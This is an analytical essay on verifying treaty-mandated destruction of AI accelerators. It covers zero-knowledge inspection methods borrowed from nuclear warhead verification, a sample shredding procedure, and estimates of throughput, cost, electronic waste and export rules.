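Inspectors can test working accelerators without learning much that is secret. In the timed computation, which is the strongest test of a working chip, they only send in random numbers and check the answers. The host can supply the software that runs on the chip, so inspectors don't have to see the firmware. They do learn the chip's speed and memory size, but an agreement that limits computing power requires those figures anyway. Once a random sample has passed, inspectors can watch the rest go into the machine without opening any packages.

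Accelerators that no longer work are harder to check, because inspectors have to resort to X-rays. The host could operate the X-ray scanner and keep the images, but inspectors would then have to trust a scanner that belongs to the party they are checking. Specialists in nuclear disarmament have been struggling with that problem for decades.

### What the warhead researchers tried

Inspectors can confirm that a container holds a real nuclear warhead by measuring its radiation, but the measurement reveals how much plutonium or uranium the warhead contains and how its pieces fit together. Since the early 1990s, researchers have proposed avoiding this with information barriers, which measure the secret object and show the inspector only an agreed result, such as a green or red light.

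Some information barriers check agreed attributes, such as whether an object contains at least a certain mass of plutonium. Glaser, Barak and Goldston point out in *A New Approach to Nuclear Warhead Verification Using a Zero-Knowledge Protocol* that once the parties fix the thresholds, the host knows exactly which kinds of cheating will pass. An attribute test for accelerators might require a die of at least 700 mm² and five memory stacks, and a factory reject would pass because it has both. Other barriers compare the object with a template, which is a measurement of a reference object that both sides accept as real. A template test is stricter, but somebody has to store the template, which is itself a secret.

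Glaser and colleagues wanted to avoid recording the secret at all. They borrowed an idea from cryptography, the zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a claim is true without revealing anything else. In their example, Alice wants to prove to Bob that two bags hold the same number of marbles without revealing the number. She prepares ten pairs of buckets and puts the same random number of marbles in both buckets of each pair. Bob chooses nine pairs and checks that the buckets in each pair match. Alice then empties one bag into each bucket of the last pair, and Bob counts the marbles in both. If the totals match, the bags held the same number, but Bob can't tell what that number was because he never saw how many marbles were already in the buckets.

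*A zero-knowledge protocol for nuclear warhead verification* (2014) describes the best-known way to verify a warhead without revealing its design. The protocol sends a beam of neutrons through the warhead and counts how many come out at each point. Suppose the parties agree that every detector should end with 1,200 counts, and that a genuine warhead adds 500 at one particular point. The host privately preloads that detector with 700. A genuine warhead brings it to 1,200, like all the others, so the inspectors see a uniform picture with only random noise. A fake that lets more neutrons through and adds 650 would bring it to 1,350. The noise is about 35 counts, so the inspectors would notice the extra 150.

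A cheating host could preload 550 so that the fake passes. To prevent this, the host has to prepare one set of detectors for the reference warhead and another for the warhead under test, and the inspectors decide at the last moment which set to use on which warhead. If they swap the sets, the fake ends with 1,350 and the reference with 1,050. The host has an even chance of escaping detection in each round. Glaser (2015) puts the inspectors' confidence at 50% after one round and 95% after five.

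Philippe, Goldston and colleagues (2016) tested the idea in *A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification*, using 2-inch cubes of aluminium and steel under a hood. Their seven detectors contained droplets that turn into visible bubbles when neutrons hit them, so the detectors had no electronics to tamper with. They compared a reference pattern of cubes with an identical pattern and four altered ones, and could confirm matching objects and pick out significantly different ones.

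They also worked out the odds for a host that presents ten objects, nine of them identical fakes. If the only genuine preload happens to meet the only genuine object, which has a 1 in 10 chance, nothing looks wrong. Otherwise the host has to hope that the test misses a mismatch. If that happens 10% of the time, the host escapes with probability

1/10 + 0.1 × (1 − 1/10) = 0.19

and repeating the test lowers this further.

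Marleau, Brubaker and colleagues at Sandia, a US nuclear weapons laboratory, were less convinced. In *Zero Knowledge Protocol*, they note that the method shows only that objects are alike. Empty containers would all match one another, so inspectors need a reference warhead they trust, and must guard it between inspections. A failed test can also leak secrets. If the neutron source never switched on, the detectors would show the preload itself, and anyone could subtract it from 1,200. If a warhead sits slightly out of place, the edges of its parts appear in the picture, and even errors too small to notice could add up over many measurements. As a partial remedy, they suggest pooling the detectors' results so that nobody knows which detector produced which count.

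*A physically cryptographic warhead verification system using neutron induced nuclear resonances* describes another approach, in which the host hides the object's exact contents by placing an "encrypting filter" in the beam with it. Inspectors don't know the filter's thickness and see only the combined effect of the filter and the object, which gives them an upper limit on what the object contains.

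### From warheads to accelerators

A reference accelerator is much easier to obtain than a reference warhead. Inspectors can take an accelerator at random from a running data centre and test it by running computations on it. If they lose track of it overnight, they can test it again or pick another. They can't test a warhead by setting it off, so they must rely on where it came from, for example by choosing one from a deployed missile.

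The measurement would be harder on chips because the bumps under a processor die are a fraction of a millimetre apart, while the cubes in the neutron experiment were 5 centimetres wide. Film preloaded with the negative of an X-ray image could in principle turn uniformly grey for a genuine package, but the film and the package would have to line up within a few hundredths of a millimetre, or the outlines of the bumps would show. Zero-knowledge comparison has not yet been tried on chips, and *Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads* (2025) notes that the existing systems for warheads often need specialised hardware and can make only a limited number of measurements.

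A lower-resolution scanner may be enough. It could divide the package into a dozen zones, add up how much X-ray energy each zone absorbs, and compare the totals with those of the reference. This would detect a missing memory stack or an empty package without recording individual bumps. It might not detect blank silicon with realistic bumps, so the parties would have to decide whether that risk justifies a sharper image.

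### Trusting the measuring device

Both sides have to trust the scanner, whatever it measures. The host wants assurance that it leaks nothing, which specialists call certification. Inspectors want assurance, called authentication, that the green light reflects a real measurement and that the host hasn't added a hidden switch. Kütt and Glaser (2019) report in *Vintage electronics for trusted radiation measurements and verified dismantlement of nuclear weapons* that after thirty years of research, nobody had built an information barrier that met both demands. Most designs relied on complex processors or proprietary software.

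Their answer was to use a processor too old and too simple to hide anything. They built a radiation detector around an Apple IIe, a home computer from the early 1980s. Its 6502 processor has 4,237 transistors, and enthusiasts have reconstructed the whole circuit from photographs. Its makers could hardly have planted a backdoor for warhead inspections that nobody had yet thought of. The machine sorts radiation into twelve energy bands and compares the count in each band, *M*, with the reference count, *T*, by adding up

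(*M* − *T*)² / *T*

over the twelve bands. A low total means a match. Kütt and Glaser could detect subtle differences in two to three minutes.

An accelerator scanner with a dozen zones could use the same sum, and the same processor could easily calculate it. The timed computation needs a modern server, but inspectors can bring their own server because the computation involves none of the host's secrets.

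Using old processors doesn't rule out tampering with other parts of the scanner, such as its X-ray detector. Inspectors can reduce this risk by choosing at random among copies. Suppose the host builds 20 identical scanners, and the inspectors pick one to use and ten to take apart. If the host has tampered with one scanner, the chance that the inspectors use it is 5%. If it has tampered with two, the chance that they use one and don't open the other is 4.7%, so tampering with more doesn't help. This protects the host's secrets because the scanner in use never leaves the plant and the ten that the inspectors take home have never scanned anything secret.

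This works only if the inspectors can recognise tampering. The same microscopes that could expose the host's secrets are useful for this. IACR (2022), an association of cryptographers, announced a trial in which one team made small changes to the layouts of four chips and another team looked for them by comparing microscope images with the design files. The chips ranged from the 90-nanometre to the 28-nanometre generation, and the researchers found the results encouraging. Checking a modern processor this way is still an unsolved problem, as Baker and colleagues warn, which is another reason to build the scanner from old parts.

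### Keeping the residue from both sides

Letting inspectors watch the residue pass behind a window is fairly safe, because its circuits are far too small to see with the naked eye or an ordinary camera. The danger is that an inspector could carry a fragment out under a fingernail or in the sole of a shoe, since a 2 mm piece of a processor die weighs about 7 milligrams.

The inspectors also have to consider that the host might retrieve a memory stack that the shredder missed. A joint seal deals with both problems. Each side puts its own seal on every container, so neither can open one without the other noticing. Sieving and chemical analysis take place inside the plant, on equipment that stays there, and the samples go back into the container. Inspectors change clothes on the way in and out. If the smelter belongs to a company in a third country, both sides should travel with the containers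 and watch them go into the furnace, since a host that distrusts the inspectors has no more reason to trust the company.

Harack and colleagues advise keeping AI infrastructure away from sensitive sites where possible. This is easy to do with a destruction plant, which the host can build far from its laboratories and military bases so that visiting inspectors will see nothing else of interest.

### A procedure for 10,000 accelerators

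The following illustrative procedure combines the methods described so far, and nobody has tried it. It assumes the hardest case, an in-house accelerator that the host has never sold. The batch contains 10,000 accelerators, of which 9,800 work and 200 do not.

| Step | What the inspectors see | What the host sees |
|---|---|---|
| 1. At its own site, the host removes the storage drives and leaves the accelerators unplugged for at least an hour. | Nothing | All its data |
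| 2. Inspectors examine the empty plant, fit the shredder's screen and choose one of 20 scanners. | The machines, and the inside of ten spare scanners | Which scanner they chose, once they have chosen |
| 3. Inspectors pick ten reference accelerators at random from a running data centre and test them with timed computations. | Serial numbers and answers | Which accelerators they picked |
| 4. The batch arrives in sealed containers. Both sides check the seals and compare serial numbers with the register. | Closed modules with their heat sinks on | The same |
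| 5. Each working module has a 3% chance of going to the test bench as it reaches the end of the line. | Answers, and whether power exceeds the agreed level | The random numbers sent to its chips |
| 6. The scanner compares every dead module with a reference. | A green or red light | The same light, and no stored image |
| 7. Workers remove heat sinks, batteries and firmware chips, and grind the firmware chips separately. | Every part that comes off, through a window | Every part, at close range |
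| 8. Modules go through the shredder and its 2 mm screen. | The number of modules and any stops | The same |
| 9. A machine sieves and weighs all the residue. Pieces that are too large go back to the shredder. | Weights, and fragments behind glass | The same |
| 10. A closed mill grinds the residue to powder, which falls into drums. Both sides seal each drum. | Weights and seal numbers | The same |

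Testing about 294 working modules on the bench gives the inspectors a 95% chance of catching a host that has slipped in 100 replicas, but only about a 25% chance if it has slipped in ten.

The rule for red lights shouldn't force the host to reveal anything. The host could withdraw the module without explanation, and the accelerator would stay on the register as working. But a host that could keep resubmitting the same serial number would eventually get a fake through. If a fake passes 10% of the time, its chance of passing at least once is 19% in two attempts and 65% in ten. The annex could allow one retest to catch honest errors, and after that accept only a working accelerator of the same model. The ten references go into the shredder last, and the host gets credit for them.

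At half a kilogram per module, the batch leaves about 5 tonnes of powder, enough to fill 25 drums of 200 kilograms each. The drums stay in a locked room until they go to the smelter, and the host and the inspectors each have a camera there. The inspectors can refuse to give credit for the batch if somebody breaks one of their seals, but if somebody breaks the host's seal, the design may already have been stolen, which no later check can undo. The host should therefore control who enters the room, while the inspectors keep their camera on the lids.

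## Throughput, cost and electronic waste

Ten thousand accelerators would make a good trial batch, but an agreement between the US and China would probably cover millions. Nobody seems to have published how fast a machine can grind accelerators to 2 mm, or what a plant with many inspectors would cost. Many of the figures in this section are therefore round-number assumptions that would have to be replaced with measurements from a trial.

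### How many accelerators there are

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* puts the world's total AI computing capacity at more than 15 million H100 equivalents. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* dates that estimate to January 2026 and reports that the hardware needs over 10 gigawatts of power. The estimate totals sales by the main vendors, so it may include retired chips, and it excludes 2026 sales.

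Fifteen million H100 equivalents amount to far fewer than 15 million accelerators, because each newer accelerator counts as more than one H100. Epoch AI estimates from Nvidia's revenue that Nvidia had shipped about 4.3 million H100s and H200s and 2.5 million Blackwell GPUs by October 2025. At 2.5 H100s per Blackwell GPU, those 6.8 million packages equal about 10.7 million H100s. Planners of a destruction plant need the package count, because the plant processes physical packages.

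Counting dies instead of packages can double the reported number of Blackwell GPUs. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, spoke of 6 million shipped outside China by October 2025, but Epoch AI points out that he was counting dies, so the number of packages was 3 million.

### How long a million would take

The time needed to shred a stock is

*T* = *N* × *m* / (*r* × *h* × *k*)

where *N* is the number of accelerators, *m* the weight that goes into the machine for each one, *r* the weight a machine can shred per hour, *h* the hours it runs per day and *k* the number of machines. Suppose that a disintegrator with a 2 mm screen handles 100 kilograms an hour and runs 16 hours a day, which leaves the night for cleaning and changing knives.

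The weight depends on how much the host takes apart first. We assumed earlier that a package weighs 50 grams and a module without its heat sink weighs 500 grams. We assume the heat sink adds 1.5 kilograms. Nvidia's own eight-GPU H100 server weighs about 130 kilograms.

| What goes into the machines | Weight for a million accelerators | Time with one machine | Time with ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Packages only | 50 tonnes | 31 days | 3 days |
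| Modules without heat sinks | 500 tonnes | 313 days | 31 days |
| Modules with heat sinks | 2,000 tonnes | 3.4 years | 125 days |
| Whole servers | 16,250 tonnes | 28 years | 2.8 years |

The times are inversely proportional to the assumed throughput. If each machine processed only 20 kilograms an hour, ten machines would take 156 days to process the modules. Buying more machines would easily solve this for the modules, but it's a poor solution for whole servers, because processing them in a month would take over 300 machines.

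Removing the modules by hand is safer than shredding whole servers coarsely and pulling out the steel with magnets before the fine grinding. Shredding whole servers would save the host a lot of time, but an HBM stack could get wedged in a folded piece of server case and leave the plant with the steel.

Shredding is only one stage, and the slowest stage limits overall throughput. The next table shows what a plant would need to process a million accelerators in 500 hours, or about a month of 16-hour days. It assumes that 5% of them are dead.

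| Stage | Assumed pace | Needed at any one time |
|---|---|---|
| Take modules out of servers | 10 minutes each | 333 workers |
| Test a sample of 3,000 | 8 at once in 15 minutes | 1 test bench |
| Test every accelerator instead | 8 at once in 15 minutes | 63 test benches |
| Scan the dead modules | 5 minutes each | 9 scanners |
| Remove heat sinks, batteries and firmware chips | 5 minutes each | 167 workers |
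| Shred the modules | 100 kilograms an hour | 10 disintegrators |
| Melt the residue in small furnaces | 100 kilograms in 2 hours | 20 furnaces |

Dismantling is the likely bottleneck. With ten disintegrators but only 50 people removing heat sinks, the job would take 104 days, and the machines would be idle most of that time. The first stage, removing the modules, is easier to staff because technicians can work at many data centres at once. But the heat sinks have to stay on until the last test, so workers have to remove them at the plant in front of inspectors.

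Eight people spent 23 days packing up Titan, which had 18,688 GPUs. If they worked eight hours a day, that was just under five minutes of labour per GPU, and they were only moving equipment out of the building. By this rough comparison, fifteen minutes seems plausible for removing and stripping a module.

Removing the packages from their modules first would reduce the amount of material to shred by 90%, but it makes little sense at these rates. Desoldering a million packages at 10 minutes each would take 167,000 hours of skilled work and save nine shredders. The loose packages would also need close guarding.

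Furnace capacity limits throughput only if the parties insist on melting the residue separately. The Rönnskär smelter could process all 500 tonnes in less than two days at its normal capacity, but it would mix them with other scrap.

For comparison, ITPro's *The long goodnight* reports that the computer maker HPE processes about 4.3 million pieces of used equipment a year at two centres in Scotland and Massachusetts, roughly half of it from data centres. A million accelerators a month is nearly three times that rate. HPE works without foreign inspectors, but it has to test and sort equipment of every kind, while a destruction plant would handle the same few models.

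A plant of this size would also destroy accelerators faster than they were produced in 2025. Blackwell shipments averaged about 200,000 a month over roughly their first year, by Epoch AI's count. The parties would therefore probably spend more time agreeing on a procedure and building the plant than running it.

### What it would cost

The assumed prices in this table are meant to be generous. The equipment counts come from the 500-hour plan, in which every accelerator is tested.

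| Item | Assumption | Cost for a million accelerators |
|---|---|---|
| Workers | 260,000 hours at $40 | $10.4 million |
| Inspectors | 50 on duty at $150 an hour | $3.8 million |
| Disintegrators | 10 at $200,000 | $2.0 million |
| Test benches and scanners | 63 at $100,000 and 9 at $500,000 | $10.8 million |
| Transport | 154 guarded truckloads at $10,000 | $1.5 million |
| Smelting | 500 tonnes at $2,000 | $1.0 million |
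| Total | | $29.5 million |

That is about $30 per accelerator. It leaves out the building, insurance and security guards, which could easily double it.

The accelerators are worth far more. Huang said that Nvidia had earned $100 billion from 4 million Hopper GPUs. Epoch AI calculates that this is $25,000 each, so a million cost their buyers about $25 billion. A used accelerator may sell for less, although high rental prices suggest that the discount is modest. Direct costs are about 0.1% of the purchase price, and would still be just over 1% if every assumption in the table were ten times too low.

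Cost is therefore a weak reason to skimp on verification. Testing a sample instead of every accelerator would save 62 test benches, worth $6.2 million, or about $6 per accelerator. With a sample of 3,000, a host that substituted 100 replicas would have about a 74% chance of escaping detection, and the 100 real accelerators it kept cost $2.5 million new. Parties might still prefer sampling because it's less intrusive or needs fewer people.

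Disposal contracts could delay destruction more than its cost would. Mark Parsons, who directs the University of Edinburgh's supercomputing centre, told ITPro that the supplier of a large system normally holds the right to dispose of it. Centres accept this partly because it lowers the price. Suppliers then resell the parts or keep them as spares. A government that had promised to destroy such a machine would first have to override the supplier's rights or buy them out.

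### Why estimates of AI's electronic waste differ so much

The modules from a million accelerators would add 500 tonnes to the world's electronic waste, which came to 62 million tonnes in 2022, according to the UN figure that ITPro cites. Broader estimates of AI's electronic waste are far larger than 500 tonnes and vary by a factor of 100.

The highest estimate comes from Basel Action Network, a group that campaigns against exporting hazardous waste to poorer countries. *AI E-Waste May be 40 to 60 Times What Has Been Estimated* (2026) projects that owners could retire 395 to 617 million tonnes of AI-driven equipment between 2025 and 2050, including 8.6 to 13.1 million tonnes in 2030 alone.

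The model starts from data-centre capacity. Clubic's French summary, *L’essor de l’IA produirait assez de déchets électroniques pour faire 6 fois*, gives the main inputs. A 100-megawatt site holds 7,000 tonnes of equipment, of which cooling makes up 35%, power distribution 34%, and servers with their accelerators 13%. The group assumes that owners replace accelerators and the servers around them every two to three years, networking every three to four, cooling and backup power every five, and power distribution every eight.

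Dividing each share by its lifetime and adding up the results means that owners replace about 20% of the total weight every year. The group expects 202 gigawatts of capacity in 2030, so

202 × 70,000 × 0.20 ≈ 2.8 million tonnes

which is its published figure for data centres that year. The remaining 5.8 to 10.3 million tonnes come from outside them. Mediasat's *AI could generate up to 13 million tonnes of e-waste a year* (2026) explains that the group expects new AI features to push people and businesses into replacing phones and computers sooner.

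That second part is much more speculative, because people replace phones for many reasons. It also makes up most of the headline total. Interpolating between the years in Clubic's table gives roughly 170 million tonnes from data centres by 2050, 43% of the low total and 28% of the high one.

The data-centre part of the group's model appears to include ordinary data centres, many of which would exist without AI. Its table starts with 122 gigawatts in 2024, while Epoch AI counted a little over 10 gigawatts of AI chips at the start of 2026.

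Earlier studies covered much less equipment. Peng Wang, Asaf Tzachor and colleagues published one in *Nature Computational Science* in 2024. It covered only AI servers and their components, and projected a total of 1.2 to 5 million tonnes of electronic waste from 2023 to 2030, according to Resource Recycling (2024). *AI Waste Coming*, a press article reposted by the Zero Waste Institute, notes that the study left out cooling systems. In its highest scenario, demand for computing grew by 136% a year, according to *Garbage Out*.

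DW gives the 5 million tonnes as a yearly figure, which is probably a mistake. Mediasat cites an earlier estimate, apparently from the same study, of up to 2.5 million tonnes a year by 2030. The two numbers are consistent if the 5 million tonnes is a cumulative total and waste roughly doubles every year, because the last year then accounts for about half of the total.

De Vries-Gao, a researcher at VU Amsterdam, estimated only 131,000 to 224,800 tonnes of electronic waste for 2030. He based his estimate on the number of AI servers that factories could realistically make, a limit that the earlier projections had largely left out.

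| Estimate | Waste in 2030 | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| De Vries-Gao | 0.13 to 0.22 million tonnes | AI servers, limited by what factories can make |
| Wang, Tzachor and colleagues | Up to 2.5 million tonnes | AI servers, driven by demand |
| Basel Action Network, data centres | 2.8 million tonnes | All equipment, apparently in all data centres |
| Basel Action Network, total | 8.6 to 13.1 million tonnes | The same, plus phones, computers and telecom equipment |

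Scope explains most of the gap, as the Basel Action Network says, but some of it remains when the estimates cover the same equipment. If servers and accelerators make up 13% of the weight and last two and a half years, the group's model implies about 735,000 tonnes of them in 2030, three to six times De Vries-Gao's estimate. The group's claim of "40 to 60 times" also depends on the benchmark. It fits a benchmark of about 220,000 tonnes, close to De Vries-Gao's upper figure, but the group's total is only three to five times as high as 2.5 million tonnes.

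Assuming short lifetimes also raises the estimate. The group acknowledges published work by Google and Microsoft suggesting that the companies' servers could last five to six years. Simon McIntosh-Smith, who directs the Bristol Centre for Supercomputing, told ITPro that the largest cloud companies move older GPUs to other work when they buy new ones. An accelerator that leaves the newest cluster after two years may be used for several more.

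De Vries-Gao's figures for servers are the most relevant comparison for an agreement. Even his low figure is about 260 times the 500 tonnes of modules from a million accelerators. Most of those accelerators would become waste within a few years anyway, so destroying them mainly produces the waste sooner. Destruction adds to the long-run total only if owners buy replacements they wouldn't otherwise have bought.

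### Sparing everything except the accelerators

The amount of waste depends mostly on whether the rest of the data centre is scrapped too. An H100 needs about 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of server and cooling power, so a 100-megawatt site can run about 70,000 of them. Their modules weigh 35 tonnes without heat sinks, or 0.5% of the 7,000 tonnes on the site. Scrapping entire sites would produce about 98,000 tonnes of waste per million accelerators, nearly 200 times as much as shredding only the modules.

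Cost supports the same conclusion. SemiAnalysis estimated in 2023, in figures quoted by Epoch AI, that the eight GPUs in an H100 server cost $195,000 and the whole server cost about $34,000 per GPU. That is about $272,000 per server, of which about $77,000 is for parts other than the GPUs. For the 125,000 servers that hold a million H100s, those other parts cost about $9.6 billion when new.

An annex could therefore follow the US military's code C and require hosts to destroy only the modules. Hosts could then reuse the power supplies, cooling, racks and ordinary networking.

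Newer systems are harder to separate. Most Blackwell GPUs sit in NVL72 racks, where one ordinary Nvidia processor shares a board with two GPUs. Workers could desolder the processor, but this would be delicate work next to the parts that the agreement requires them to destroy. Shredding the whole board would be simpler, though it would also destroy the processor.

The building may also be hard to repurpose. Clubic reports that a rack of AI hardware draws 50 to 140 kilowatts, compared with 5 to 15 for an ordinary rack. Most other computing could use the building's power lines and cooling but would leave much of their capacity idle.

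The stronger objection is that an empty AI data centre makes it easier to start again. If the deal collapsed, the host would need only new accelerators and servers, because the power and cooling would already be in place. It could move in uncounted accelerators on the first day. Parties that care most about breakout time may therefore want to dismantle some of the electrical equipment too. But transformers and pumps are much easier to replace than accelerators, so destroying them would delay a restart by months in most places. Having inspectors watch a known, empty site would cost far less than scrapping it.

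Reusing and recycling hardware could cut AI's electronic waste by up to 86%, according to DW's report on the 2024 study, and HPE says it finds a new use for about 83% of what it processes. An agreement would rule out reuse of the accelerators' dies and memory stacks.

### Metals, grinding and carbon

If each module contains the assumed 100 grams of copper and 0.1 grams of gold, a million accelerators contain 100 tonnes of copper and 100 kilograms of gold. The copper would be worth $1 million at $10,000 a tonne, and the gold would be worth $13 million at $130 a gram. Selling both could pay for nearly half of the direct costs, if the assumed gold content is right.

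Fine grinding can make some materials harder to recover. Gold lies in thin layers on contacts and connectors, and grinding can turn it into dust that sticks to machinery or gets caught in filters. Recyclers who sort shredded boards by size, density or magnetism also have difficulty separating tiny fragments of copper, plastic and glass.

A plant that sends everything to a copper smelter doesn't need to sort it first. The operators can press the powder and the dust from the filters into blocks so that the furnace's gases don't carry them away. If they still lost a fifth of the gold, the loss would be $2.6 million, or less than $3 per accelerator. Metal recovery therefore justifies collecting the dust carefully, but not using a coarser screen that might let memory stacks through.

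Accelerators contain only a small share of a data centre's copper. The Basel Action Network estimates that the cables and power bars at a 100-megawatt site contain about 2,700 tonnes of it, according to Clubic. The site's 70,000 accelerators contain about 7 tonnes. A host can reduce the environmental damage much more by reusing or recycling the wiring than by adjusting the shredder.

Recycling the metals doesn't recover the energy that went into making the chips. Nvidia puts the emissions from making an eight-GPU H100 board at about 1.3 tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent, or roughly 164 kilograms per accelerator. Making replacements for a million H100s would emit about 164,000 tonnes. An H100 running at 700 watts, on a grid that emits 0.4 kilograms per kilowatt-hour, causes another 164 kilograms of emissions in about 24 days. Destroying accelerators without replacing them would therefore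 probably reduce total emissions.

### Dust and exports

The finest grinding creates the most dangerous dust. For ordinary dust fine enough to reach the lungs, US workplace rules set a limit of 5 milligrams per cubic metre of air, averaged over an eight-hour shift. The limits for metals such as lead are much lower. In the weighing example, a batch of 1,000 modules lost 5 kilograms. If a tenth of that escaped as fine dust, diluting it to the 5-milligram limit would take 100,000 cubic metres of clean air, enough to fill a hall 100 metres square and 10 metres high. Ten machines running at full speed would process a batch of that size every half hour.

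The machines therefore need sealed housings and strong dust extraction. Fine aluminium, plastic and silicon dust can also explode, so the filters need protection against sparks. Spraying water into the mill would keep the dust down, but it would also make the residue heavier, so inspectors would have to dry the residue before using its weight as evidence.

Exporting the residue falls under the Basel Convention, which restricts trade in hazardous waste and since January 2025 has required the importing country's consent for all electronic waste. Developing Telecoms' *New report highlights vast US export of e-waste to developing countries* notes that the US is the only industrialised country that hasn't ratified the convention. Members can trade such waste with a non-member only under a separate agreement. If an American host wanted to use a smelter in Sweden or Belgium, the paperwork could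 take longer than the shredding, and the host's accelerators would stay on the register until the residue was melted.

Broken accelerators might not be covered by these rules. UNCTAD's *Digital Economy Report 2024* (2024) notes that countries can choose not to treat repairable equipment as waste. A customs officer could therefore clear a crate of broken H100s as goods for repair, even though the MIRI draft counts each one as a working chip. The annex should apply its own rules on moving accelerators, however national waste law classifies them.

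Some equipment sent for ordinary recycling also ends up overseas. Basel Action Network's *Following the Smoke* (2025) describes a trade, worth about a billion dollars by the group's estimate, in which American brokers appear to help send electronic waste to developing countries. The group says the exporters are often certified as responsible recyclers. Fortune (2025) reports that undocumented workers in those countries strip wires and dismantle devices without protection, and that Thai authorities seized 238 tons of American waste at Bangkok's port in May 2025.

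Those workshops take equipment apart by hand, so if a dead accelerator reached one, its chip package could be removed and salvaged. A recycler's certificate shouldn't count as proof of destruction under an agreement, and no accelerator should leave the plant before it has been shredded.
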